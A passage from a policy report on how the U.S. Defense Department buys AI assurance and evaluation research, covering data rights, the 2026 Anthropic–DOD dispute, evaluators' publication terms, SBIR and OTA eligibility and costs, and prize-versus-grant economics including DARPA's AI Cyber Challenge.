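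An agency with too few rights also can't share the test, so one DOD office might find a serious flaw but be unable to give the test to another office's contractor. If DOD disputes the restrictions a contractor claims under a FAR contract, it must still respect them until the dispute ends, even if they turn out to be unjustified. By then, the test might no longer be useful.

An agency can also demand too many rights. Officials told GAO that programs unsure of their future needs sometimes seek more rights than they will use, which can raise the price or make firms refuse to bid. A company that sells monitoring software to banks has good reason not to give DOD unlimited rights in it, because DOD could then give the source code to a competitor. A nonprofit that plans to publish its code anyway loses nothing by granting the same rights, but it may care much more about whether DOD can stop it from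 publishing.

Instead of buying every right at the start, an agency can buy the right to run a test now and a priced option to share the source code with other labs later. It should agree on the option's price while other labs are still competing for the work. It can also have a third party hold a copy of the code in escrow and release it if the lab closes. Escrow costs money, but it would be a sensible precaution with a five-person lab.

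### Open DAGIR

CDAO uses system design as well as licenses to try to avoid depending on one supplier. Its approach is called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). The government owns the underlying infrastructure and controls the interfaces, the documented connections through which programs exchange data. Companies connect their own software to those interfaces and keep their intellectual property, while the government keeps control of its data. A company can supply one part of a system without building the rest, which should help small firms.

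A testing system could work the same way. CDAO would hold the secret questions, the logs of how models behaved and the past scores. One company might supply the program that runs the tests and another the automated attacks, and either could leave without taking the government's records. A new lab could then rerun an old comparison without the previous lab's permission to use the data.

However, an open interface doesn't show how the software behind it works. If a company's scoring program is secret, CDAO can replace it but may not be able to tell why it gave a model 80%. This is a more serious problem for an evaluation than for a mapping program, because an evaluation is supposed to provide evidence. The agreement could let independent reviewers inspect the scorer under a confidentiality agreement, or at least require the company to run it on answers that experts have already graded.

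Open DAGIR is an approach rather than a legal rule, so each agreement still has to specify who owns what. For example, if a company trains a monitor on government logs, it isn't obvious whether the trained monitor counts as the government's data or the company's software.

### When the supplier limits how its product is used

Suppliers sometimes want control over what the government does, which was the issue in the 2026 dispute between DOD and Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy for DOD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how DOD was using Claude.

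The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on DOD's GenAI.mil platform. DOD insisted that Anthropic remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every DOD contract for AI services. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be labeled a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. The threat also covered Anthropic's existing agreement with DOD, according to Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

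The dispute therefore didn't start under the 2025 prototype agreement with CDAO. The court's account places that agreement in the earlier, friendlier part of the relationship. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) likewise describes the failed talks as negotiations over a long-term deal to keep licensing the models. But the dispute probably ended the prototype agreement, since DOD later canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

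Two courts have ruled on the matter under different laws. In August the California court held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, though DOD remained free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain designation, so DOD can keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that DOD could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing some national security tasks. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is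 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will.

Testing could have helped with part of the disagreement between Anthropic and DOD. Anthropic told DOD that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An independent lab could have checked that claim under realistic conditions, ideally before both sides had taken public positions. The lab couldn't have decided how much surveillance of Americans DOD should be allowed, because that is a question of law and policy.

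A lab might want limits of its own, such as a ban on using its attack software against anything except a system under test. Hegseth's order would make it hard to get DOD to agree to this if the software counts as an AI service. The lab could turn down the work, or finish it and decline the next job. Trope points out that a company usually can't stop work during a dispute under a FAR contract. When more than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, Google continued the work but didn't seek a follow-on contract. It later won other defense work, so refusing one project doesn't have to end the relationship.

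A dispute can also harm assurance labs that have no part in it. DOD barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. A lab whose monitor relied on Claude to judge other models would have had to switch models for DOD work and retest the monitor. It would be safer to design the monitor so that the lab can replace its model.

### What outside evaluators can publish

A government buyer can borrow terms from the agreements AI companies have made with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

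The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, within an agreed scope for each assessment. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have given up some control over the conclusions, which is valuable, but the exact terms matter. A narrow redaction might remove a password, or it might remove the example that persuaded the evaluators that a safeguard doesn't work. An agreed scope can prevent evaluators from studying the most worrying subject. A 90-day delay would cover more than half of the time between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so readers deciding whether to use the first model would get the warning when they were about to replace it.

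An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its criticism to keep that access, even if the developer never asks it to. A government agency that pays for the work could reduce this pressure, but only if it also secures the evaluator's access to the model. Otherwise the developer can still shut out an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The agency may also have reasons to hide a bad result, so the evaluator needs protection from the agency too.

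### Clauses for public-interest research

An agency buying research for the public benefit should ask for different terms from one buying a commercial monitoring tool. It needs enough rights to let others check and reuse the work, and the lab needs a reliable right to publish. These clauses would cover most of it:

- The lab delivers the source code, test questions, scoring rules, full logs and instructions. Another team must be able to rerun the test from these files before the agency makes the final payment.
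- The agency may run the test on any model and share it with other government offices and with evaluators who agree to keep the questions secret. These rights continue under any later contract.
- The lab keeps ownership and may sell the test or use the method elsewhere.
- Nobody may train a model on the held-out questions or show them to a developer whose model is due for testing. The lab publishes them when the parties retire the test.
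- The lab may publish its methods and results, including null results and failures. The agency has 30 days to review a draft, and the lab may go ahead if it hears nothing.
- The agency may remove only classified information, personal data, trade secrets, held-out questions and details of flaws that nobody has fixed. It can't change the conclusions. The published version marks each removal, and the lab may say whether the missing material affects its findings.
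- A delay to allow for repairs lasts no more than 90 days, unless an independent reviewer agrees that publication would still be dangerous.
- The developer keeps the tested version available for replication and permits publication on the same terms. The agency has to put this in its own agreement with the developer, because a contract with the lab can't bind the developer.
- The parties list any limits on use before work starts and name someone to settle disagreements. If they can't agree, the agency may keep using the test for a fixed period while it finds a replacement.

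The agency may have to pay more for some of these terms, and a developer could refuse the one on publication. The best time to ask for them is before the agency buys the model, when the developer could still lose the sale.

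## What it costs a small organization to take part

Before a lab can negotiate any of these clauses, it has to find a suitable call, meet the eligibility rules and write a proposal, usually without pay. Even a successful small firm can spend a lot of time on this. Pareto Frontier, which makes software that protects radio signals from jamming, has fewer than 10 employees. The Department of the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter* (2026) reports that one of its two founders, a neuroscientist who used to lead a pharmaceutical research group, took on all the nontechnical work. The company won its first Navy SBIR award in 2020 and a $10.5 million Phase III award in 2025. The Navy publicized this firm because it did well, and other firms probably gave up along the way.

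### Finding a call and registering

DOD publishes new SBIR topics on the first Wednesday of each month. According to *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, firms have about a month to question the official who wrote a topic, and then about another month to submit a proposal. A lab should ask early, because it may learn from a short conversation that the office wants something else.

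AFWERX is also replacing its traditional open topics with "focused" ones, which name a gap in the Air Force's capabilities but let firms choose the solution. The change should suit a lab with a new method, but it gives less opportunity to a lab that wants to point out a danger the Air Force has overlooked.

Calls for OTA work can be harder to find because the company that manages a consortium may send them only to members. A lab may therefore have to join before it can bid.

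According to the Defense SBIR/STTR Program, a firm has to register with the Small Business Administration, the government-wide contractor database SAM.gov and DOD's own submission portal before applying for a DOD SBIR award. Registering before a suitable topic appears makes sense, since a month is not long to both register and write a proposal.

### Writing the proposal

Regina Sims, the director of DOD's SBIR office, told a conference in May 2026 that the office had cut its instructions for applicants from roughly 90 pages to 24, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*. Small mistakes can still disqualify a proposal. The Air Force's most common reason for disqualification is that the project would run longer than the topic allows.

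Most proposals are rejected, so most of the effort spent writing them is wasted. AFWERX reports receiving about 10,000 to 12,000 proposals in the last two fiscal years and making 1,200 to 1,800 awards a year. The wording leaves unclear whether the proposal figure is also annual. If it is, between 10% and 18% of proposals win.

A lab can estimate the average cost of winning an award by dividing the cost of one proposal by the chance of success. In a hypothetical example, a proposal takes 80 hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour, and one in eight succeeds. The lab spends $8,000 on each proposal and an average of $64,000 for each award, which is more than 40% of a $150,000 Phase I award.

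A short first stage can cut this cost without changing the odds. Suppose the agency first asks for a white paper that takes 20 hours, invites a quarter of the applicants to write a full proposal, and funds half of those. The overall chance of an award is still one in eight, but the average attempt now costs $4,000, made up of $2,000 for the white paper and a quarter of the $8,000 cost of a full proposal. The average cost per award falls to $32,000. This gives small labs a strong reason to prefer OTA calls that start with a white paper, and agencies a strong reason to use the same approach elsewhere.

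### Which organizations are eligible

SBIR awards go only to for-profit companies. A company can have at most 500 employees, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's page *Small Business Innovations Programs (SBIP)*. US citizens or lawful permanent residents must own at least 51% of the company, according to AFWERX, and it normally has to spend the award in the United States.

A prototype OTA has no equivalent ownership rule, and significant participation by a nonprofit research institution is enough to satisfy section 4022.

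| Organization | SBIR | STTR | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startup | Yes, if it meets the size and ownership rules | Yes, with a research institution as its partner | Yes, usually as a nontraditional defense contractor |
| US nonprofit evaluator | Only as a subcontractor | As the research partner, if it qualifies | Yes, and its participation can satisfy the statute |
| University laboratory | Only as a subcontractor | As the research partner | Yes, and its participation can satisfy the statute |
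| UK-based institute | Can't hold an award | Can't hold an award | Possible, but security rules may prevent it |

A US startup has the most options, but it should check its ownership before it raises money. Suppose a foreign fund owns 30% of a California company and a founder on a temporary work visa owns another 25%. US citizens and permanent residents own at most 45%, so the company can't win an SBIR award even if it does all its work in California.

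A US nonprofit evaluator of any size is ineligible for SBIR awards. A for-profit subsidiary probably wouldn't qualify either, because the nonprofit, rather than individual citizens, would own it. An OTA is a much better fit. The evaluator should explain in its white paper that research is its main activity, since the statute refers to a nonprofit "research institution." It may also count as a nontraditional defense contractor, because that category depends on an organization's past defense work.

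**A university laboratory** can work with a company through STTR, and its researchers can also start their own company. *Reauthorizing the Small Business Innovation Research Program Isn't Enough* (Schönander, 2026) cites a National Academies study which found that 80% of companies with National Science Foundation Phase II awards had a founder with an academic background. In return for a license, some universities ask only for a share of the company, but others also want part of its revenue and annual fees, which can put investors off. Cornell and the University of Colorado Boulder offer simplified licenses that should save a new company some legal work.

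A UK-based institute is almost completely shut out of SBIR. A US subsidiary would fail the ownership test because its parent is British, and a US company that won an award normally couldn't spend it on work in London. The four conditions for a prototype OTA include no nationality requirement, so the institute could in principle take part. Its best chance is probably to join a US organization's bid and test a publicly available model. Export controls and secrecy would make work on a military system much harder.

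### Screening for foreign ties

Since 2022, the law has required agencies to assess the security risks of SBIR and STTR applicants. Applicants disclose their foreign affiliations and funding on a standard form, and the agency verifies the answers with analytical tools or a counterintelligence review. The agency can then make the award, attach conditions to it or refuse it.

GAO reported in November 2026 that five agencies had screened more than 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The agencies found over 1,700 possible foreign risks, including a researcher who was then a professor in China and a company that hadn't disclosed a foreign business, so at most about 6% of proposals had one. They also found over 11,000 other risks, such as weak cybersecurity. Agencies can often address a risk by adding conditions, so these figures don't measure how many firms lost awards.

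The 2026 reauthorization widened the screening. Agencies must now check for connections to organizations on eight federal lists, such as DOD's list of Chinese military companies. They must also consider licensing deals, joint ventures, investments and personal business relationships in countries of concern.

AI labs may have more foreign ties to explain than most small firms, because AI researchers often move between countries and write papers with colleagues abroad. In a five-person lab, every employee may be important enough to the project for the agency to examine their ties. The lab should collect details of these ties before it finds a topic, and should disclose even old affiliations.

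A rejected lab may not learn why it was rejected. Crowell & Moring advises clients that an agency must notify a firm in writing and identify the reason. But the U.S. Senate's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* requires notice only "as appropriate pursuant to the discretion of the Federal agency." The lab can apply again in a later round, but it will have trouble fixing the problem if the agency hasn't identified it.

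### Accounting, cybersecurity and clearances

A lab that receives a fixed price under an SBIR award or an OTA can usually keep its ordinary accounting system, at least until DOD buys the finished tool under a FAR contract that reimburses costs. One contracting official told GAO that the Space Development Agency had made it easier for nontraditional firms to take part by writing OTAs that resemble commercial contracts.

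Cybersecurity costs are harder to avoid. DOD's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a system for checking that suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. Until November 10, 2026, the Air Force asked firms to assess themselves at Level 1 or the stricter Level 2 for SBIR topics that used CMMC. A firm applying now should check whether its topic requires an outside assessor, which would cost more and take longer.

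It is less clear when CMMC applies to OTAs. According to PubKGroup's *Cyber and Other Transaction Agreements*, a DOD official said during the COVID-19 pandemic that CMMC would cover OTAs. That statement is too old to settle what DOD requires today, so a lab has to check the call and the draft agreement. A lab that will never handle DOD's sensitive data should ask the agreements officer to leave the requirement out.

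SBIR firms can use part of an award to pay for help, up to $6,500 for each Phase I project and $50,000 for each Phase II project, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). Congress has now extended this to cybersecurity and to screening for foreign involvement, and firms can use the money to train or hire their own staff. But a firm has to request the money in its proposal, and in DOD's program it counts toward the maximum award, so spending it on compliance leaves less for research.

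Classified work also requires security clearances. A lab can't apply for one on its own, because a government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Non-citizens generally can't get one, which rules out much of the AI workforce. A lab without clearances could write and check its tests on a public model, then give them to cleared government staff to run on the classified version. The lab would learn less from the results but could start much sooner.

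### Waiting for payment and reporting

An agency's decision to fund a project doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive. In April 2026, firms asked AFWERX about projects it had selected in 2025 but hadn't yet put under contract. AFWERX replied that the projects' future would depend heavily on its budget and on whether the office behind each topic still wanted the technology. It is therefore risky for a lab to hire anyone on the strength of a selection notice. Milestone payments can lengthen the wait for money.

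Some universities, including Michigan State, Penn State and the University of Washington, help their own researchers through such gaps with grants to build prototypes, typically from the mid-five to the low six figures. An independent nonprofit would need reserves or a patient donor.

Reporting is a smaller burden, but it continues throughout the project. Some consortium agreements require quarterly and final reports to the government, and the consortium manager needs information from members to write them. For SBIR, contracting officers must now cite earlier award numbers when they record a new Phase II or Phase III award. Keeping those numbers can help a lab prove that it qualifies for Phase III.

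### Who receives the OTA money

DOD uses OTAs partly to attract companies that don't normally work with it, but ten vendors accounted for $35.9 billion, or about 57%, of its $62.9 billion in prototype and production OTAs from fiscal 2021 through 2024. A breakdown of GAO's numbers shows that the concentration is less severe than this figure suggests.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
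| Four consortium managers | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Four traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon) | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Microsoft and AstraZeneca | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| Everyone else | $27.0 billion | 43% |

The consortium managers pass most of the money they receive on to members. That includes most of the $15.5 billion listed as going to Advanced Technology International, which managed the Army's GUARD award to Battelle. The other six vendors received 18% of the total directly, but their real share may be considerably higher because large contractors can also belong to consortia.

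DOD can't say exactly how much higher the figure is, because some contract records name the wrong organization. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, 84% of the relevant records named the member doing the work, and the rest named the manager. Some of these errors occur when DOD adds each new project to one large agreement, because the database then copies the manager's name into every entry and officials can't replace it.

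In four consortia that gave GAO figures, nontraditional contractors made up 80–85% of the members and led about 50–60% of the projects from fiscal 2021 through 2023. This is encouraging for a small lab, but the share of projects doesn't show how much money these contractors received. A consortium could give ten small projects to startups and one much larger project to Lockheed Martin. DOD has no dollar total of its own, so Congress told it to set up a process by December 2025 to track awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses.

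The government pays consortium managers for market research, sending out calls and recruiting members. Many consortia also charge members annual dues, and some take a percentage of each award. A 1% charge on a $900,000 agreement would be $9,000, which a lab could easily include in its price if it knew about the charge in time. Joining is probably worthwhile if the consortium regularly issues AI work. A lab that expects to bid once in three years would do better to look for a member that needs a specialist partner.

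### The argument over repeat winners

Experienced firms can spread the cost of a proposal writer, an accountant and a security officer over many SBIR awards. Schönander argues that some have come to depend on the program and crowd out newcomers. From 2010 to 2024, 70 companies won 11,971 awards worth $5.3 billion. Schönander describes these as a quarter of all SBIR awards, but they are probably a quarter of DOD's. If they were a quarter of the awards from all agencies, the agencies would have made only about 3,200 awards a year, but they made more than 6,400 SBIR and STTR awards in fiscal 2024 alone.

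Schönander also finds that repeat winners in DOD's program got an average of 56% of their revenue from SBIR. Research from the Naval Postgraduate School found that only nine of the top earners from Phases I and II were also top earners from Phase III. Officials have reason to keep choosing repeat winners because these firms have the right facilities and need less help with the rules.

Cohen et al. (2026), who took part in the National Academies' reviews of SBIR, think the criticism is mostly mistaken. Defense work is specialized, and a firm that wins repeatedly may have built skills that DOD can't easily find elsewhere. They point out that DOD's SBIR firms later attract more than $4 in other DOD funding for every SBIR dollar. This helps answer the claim that the firms produce nothing DOD wants, but it doesn't prove that SBIR caused the later funding, and a few very successful companies could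 account for much of it.

Senator Ed Markey told the Senate that 60% of winners in the previous five years were new to the program, according to the Congressional Record. This is compatible with Schönander's figures, because many winners can receive one award each while a few receive hundreds.

An assurance firm could easily end up looking like an SBIR mill. If it won a new Phase II award every year to update its tests for the latest models and had no other customers, nearly all its revenue would come from SBIR, even though it might be doing exactly what DOD needs. DOD could avoid this by paying for routine updates through Phase III contracts and saving SBIR money for new kinds of test.

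### What the proposal caps will change

The 2026 act requires every SBIR agency to limit how many proposals a firm may submit, starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October. An agency can set the limit per year, per call or per topic, but the limit must be the same for every firm. The agency can waive it for urgent topics, up to 5% of its topics in a year.

DOD limited each firm to one proposal per topic. DOD says its earlier rules allowed several proposals on a conventional topic but only one on an open topic. The Department of Health and Human Services set a much tighter limit of nine proposals a year for each firm, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026). An earlier NIH notice counted proposals from a firm's affiliates toward the nine. The new one doesn't mention affiliates, so related companies may be able to submit nine each.

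Senator Joni Ernst said the limits would favor "truly small businesses" over large companies that know how to game the system. Fewer proposals would also give evaluators more time for each one. But DOD's version will probably do little about repeat winners. Because the limit would apply to each topic separately, a firm with a large writing staff could still submit one proposal on each of 90 topics, while a five-person lab may have time for only two proposals. Markey supported the compromise partly because DOD had assured him that it would set the limit by topic. According to Markey, earlier plans would have removed more than 50 firms from the program.

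Cohen et al. object that the act adds to the administrative burden because it introduces caps without removing the older performance standards for frequent winners. The National Academies explain that those standards require a firm with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years to take a minimum share of them to Phase II. The complaint is fair for a large SBIR firm, but for a new lab, the main drawback of DOD's cap is having to choose between two good ideas for the same topic.

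AI-written proposals are another reason for the caps. Autonomy Global's account of Sims's talk links DOD's limit to concern in Congress about a surge of them, but it gives no figures for how many DOD receives or how well they do. The concern is still plausible. In the invented example, a proposal cost $8,000 and had a one-in-eight chance. If AI cut the cost to $2,000 and every firm sent four times as many, the chance would fall to one in 32. Firms would still spend $64,000 for each award, and evaluators would have four times as much to read. A cap of one per topic prevents a firm from sending many versions of the same idea, but not from sending a quick AI-written proposal to every topic.

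Schönander argues that caps need to be combined with new ways of bringing in first-time applicants. One suggestion is a lottery among proposals that pass a basic check of technical merit, probably best suited to open topics. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a modified lottery for one of its grant programs in 2013, and the projects it chose did about as well as those picked by ordinary review. A small lab would benefit because it would not have to polish a sound proposal to beat a professional writer's. But a lottery would also make AI-written proposals more attractive, since each one that passed the check would be another entry in the draw. An agency that tried a lottery would therefore need a strict annual cap as well.

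## How prizes and grants compare

An agency pays a prize only if the work succeeds, while a grant covers the work whether or not it succeeds. OTAs and SBIR awards can offer a chance at a larger contract later, which prizes and grants normally don't. Economic theory suggests that this chance often costs the agency less than a cash reward, but only if the agency will want to buy the result.

### Cash or a follow-on contract

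Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study an agency that wants an invention and then needs a firm to supply it. The agency can't see how hard the inventor works, so it can't pay for effort directly. It also doesn't know what each firm would have to spend to supply the finished product. The model runs in this order:

1. The agency commits to rules for choosing a supplier and paying the firms.
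2. The inventor pays for its own research. More effort makes a valuable invention more likely but doesn't guarantee one.
3. Everyone sees what the invention is worth to the agency. Each firm, including the inventor, privately learns what it would cost to supply it.
4. The firms report their costs. The agency decides whether to go ahead, picks a supplier and pays according to the rules.

The agency can't force a firm into a contract the firm expects to lose money on, and it can't pay more than it expects the project to be worth.

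If the agency knew every firm's costs, it would do best to pay the inventor a cash prize for a valuable invention and hire the cheapest firm to supply it. But a firm that could do the job for $4 million has no reason to admit it if the agency might pay $5 million, so the agency has to leave the supplier some profit. It can make that profit part of the inventor's reward by favoring the inventor when it chooses the supplier. A slight preference costs the agency much less than a cash prize worth the same to the inventor, because it changes the outcome only when the inventor and a rival are nearly tied.

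In the model, the agency chooses the firm with the lowest adjusted cost, as long as that figure is below the invention's value:

Rival's adjusted cost = θ + G(θ) ÷ g(θ)

Inventor's adjusted cost = θ + [1 − min(β, 1)] × G(θ) ÷ g(θ)

Here θ is the firm's true cost, G(θ) is the probability that a firm's cost is θ or lower, and g(θ) is the probability density at θ. The term G(θ) ÷ g(θ) accounts for the profit the agency has to leave the supplier. The term β measures how much the agency gains, through greater research effort, by promising the inventor another dollar. β rises with the value of the invention, because a valuable invention is a sign that the inventor worked hard.

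Che and colleagues illustrate this with two firms whose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. If that maximum and the highest possible value are both $10 million, their example gives these rules:

| Value of the invention | Inventor's cost counts as | Rival's cost counts as | Cash prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2.72 times its true level | 2 times its true level | No |
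| $7 million | 1.52 times | 2 times | No |
| $9.5 million | 1 times | 2 times | Yes |

Suppose the invention is worth $7 million, and the inventor could supply it for $4 million and the rival for $3.2 million. The inventor's adjusted cost is $6.08 million and the rival's is $6.4 million, so the inventor wins even though its actual cost is higher. The agency pays it the highest cost at which it would still have won, about $4.21 million, so the inventor gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. In this example, the agency favors the inventor once the invention is worth more than $5 million and adds cash only above about $9.2 million. Below $5 million, the agency favors the rival, which punishes the inventor for a poor result.

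These rules assume that the agency can prove what the invention is worth. Che and colleagues also consider the case in which it can't, which is closer to AI assurance because a court would have trouble valuing a test suite. In that case, the agency gives the inventor the same preference whenever it goes ahead, and never puts the inventor at a disadvantage. The inventor still has a reason to work hard, because the agency will go ahead only if the invention seems worth the price. The agency again uses cash only after it has favored the inventor as much as it usefully can.

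### How far the theory fits an OTA

A prototype OTA with follow-on production works in much the same way. If the lab's prototype is good enough for DOD to want more, DOD can give the lab the follow-on work without a new competition. Che and colleagues cite this authority as an example of a contract used as a reward.

DOD can award all of the follow-on work to the inventor, whereas the preference recommended in the model still lets another firm win by being much cheaper. South Korea uses a similar preference for infrastructure projects that companies propose themselves. The proposing company gets a bonus of 5% of the total score in the later competition, or 10% if the government adopts the proposal unchanged. An agency could likewise give the lab that invented a test suite extra points in a competition to run it.

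The best arrangement also depends on who would do the later work well. The lab that wrote a test suite probably knows best how to update it, which is a reason to have the same lab do both jobs. A five-person lab that invents a monitoring method may be much worse than a large software company at running it around the clock, in which case a separate competition for the later work makes more sense.

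The theory doesn't help much with assurance research that no agency will buy at scale. Once someone has published a proof about when test results carry over to new situations, no one needs a supplier for it. The agency has no later contract to offer, so cash or a grant has to provide the whole reward. The model also has only one buyer and no outside market. If a result is worth $1 million to DARPA and $20 million to everyone else, an agency that counts only its own benefit would pay at most $1 million for it.

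The model also assumes that the inventor can pay for its research, which a large company usually can and a small nonprofit often can't.

### The same project paid three ways

The invented monitoring tool from the discussion of milestones shows how much this matters. Its three stages cost the lab $0.3 million, $0.5 million and $0.9 million, with chances of success of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so all three succeed 24% of the time. With milestone payments, the government expected to pay $1.232 million. A single prize for the finished tool has the same expected cost if

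Prize = $1.232 million ÷ 0.24 ≈ $5.13 million.

The lab's average profit is still $100,000, but it now receives nothing unless everything works. If stage 3 fails, it loses the full $1.7 million it has spent.

A grant that reimburses the lab's costs removes this risk. If work stops at the first failure, the government pays $1.132 million on average, the same as under a contract that reimburses costs with no fee.

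| Method | Government's average cost | Most the government could pay | Lab's average profit | Lab's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payments | $1.232 million | $3.3 million | $100,000 | $0.4 million |
| Single prize | $1.232 million | $5.13 million | $100,000 | $1.7 million |
| Grant that stops at the first failure | $1.132 million | $1.7 million | $0 | $0 |

The grant looks best on these figures, but they take the chances of success as given. A lab with a grant loses nothing if it works slowly or reports a half-finished stage as a success. The grant's lower cost also depends on the agency noticing a failure and stopping payment. If the agency let the lab spend the full $1.7 million whatever happened, perhaps to find out why stage 2 had failed, the grant would cost $568,000 more on average.

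A prize gives the lab the strongest reason to finish. At the start of stage 3, the lab would continue under the prize unless its chance of success fell below about 18%, compared with 45% under the milestone payments. This is good if the agency badly wants the tool, but the lab may waste money on a project that will probably fail.

Competition makes the prize less attractive to labs. Suppose a second lab enters with the same costs and chances, the two succeed or fail independently, and a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed. The chance that the agency gets a working tool rises from 24% to 42%, but each lab's chance of winning falls to about 21%, so a $5.13 million prize would leave each losing about $48,000 on average. To restore the average profit of $100,000, the agency would have to offer about $5.8 million, and its expected cost would double to about $2.46 million. Some labs would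 enter even if they expected to lose money, because the contest might bring publicity or customers, but an independent lab with no product to sell gains less from either.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is the closest comparison, because DARPA planned to fund small firms through SBIR and then switched to prizes. Entrants built AI systems that find and fix security flaws in ordinary software without human help. DARPA scored the entrants using planted flaws, and an agency might test a monitoring tool the same way, although judging whether an AI system is safe is a different task.

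When DARPA announced the contest in August 2023, it planned to pay up to seven small businesses, chosen through an SBIR call, to take part (DARPA, 2023). Anyone else could enter without funding. Firms seeking the SBIR money had to fill in a Phase II technical template, and DARPA also supplied a milestone template (DARPA, *AIxCC News (9-29-23)*, 2023). Proposals were due on October 3. Later that month, DARPA reopened the call until November 9 and let firms revise their proposals (DARPA, *AIxCC News (10-26-23)*, 2023). On December 13, it canceled the call and opened a prize track for small businesses instead (DARPA, 2024).

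DARPA's only stated reason for the new track was that it would help small businesses compete (*AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023), but the SBIR track would also have done that.

DARPA probably replaced the SBIR track because of a conflict over publishing the code. It wanted the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, but an agency can't make a firm give up its SBIR data protection to win an award. The change log in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) shows that DARPA revised its open-source requirements on the day it reopened the SBIR call and again on the day it replaced the SBIR track. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Under the final rules, a firm could take the small-business prize and keep its code secret unless it reached the final, so DARPA might have been able to attach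 the same condition to the later prizes while still using SBIR.

DARPA was also short of time. At its average pace for SBIR awards in fiscal 2021, it would have signed agreements in late April 2024, about four weeks after the contest was due to start. The prize track took 96 days from opening to payment.

### Paying firms before they had built anything

Small businesses applied for the prize track with a one-page abstract and a concept paper of at most 20 pages. Government judges based 35% of the score on evidence of feasibility and 35% on the technical approach. The abstract, the plan for releasing the code and the overall quality of the submission counted for 10% each. In March 2024, DARPA named seven winners, who received $1 million each (DARPA, 2024).

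These were legally prizes, but they worked more like grants. The firms needed a good plan but not a working system. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), Trail of Bits, one of the eventual winners, described the $1 million as money to fund participation. The seven finalists received another $2 million each after the semifinal in August 2024, so DARPA had paid $21 million of its planned $29.5 million in prizes before the final began. These early payments limited the entrants' risk much as milestone payments do.

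The table combines the prizes with the final scores from the competition's database, as reported in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H added later.

| Final place | Team | Score | Concept prize | Semifinal prize | Final prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | None | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $6 million |
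| 3 | Theori | 210.7 | None | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 4 | all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | None | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.9 | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.6 | $1 million | $2 million | None | $3 million |

Four of the seven firms with concept prizes reached the final. If all seven were among the 42 semifinal entrants, only three of the other 35 teams reached it. The judges may have recognized the stronger teams, or the money may have made them stronger, and one contest isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The proposals poorly predicted the order of the finalists, since the three teams without concept prizes came first, third and fourth. DARPA first planned to fill its funded places with the seven best proposals,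 and an agency that did this without leaving the contest open to others would have missed the winner.

On the same assumption, DARPA paid ten of the 42 teams, and the other 32 bore all their own costs. The rules also said DARPA didn't have to pay the prizes if Congress didn't provide the money.

### What the final showed

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team's system examined copies of real programs in which the organizers had hidden 63 flaws. A proof that a flaw existed earned one or two points and a working patch earned three to six. Late answers earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

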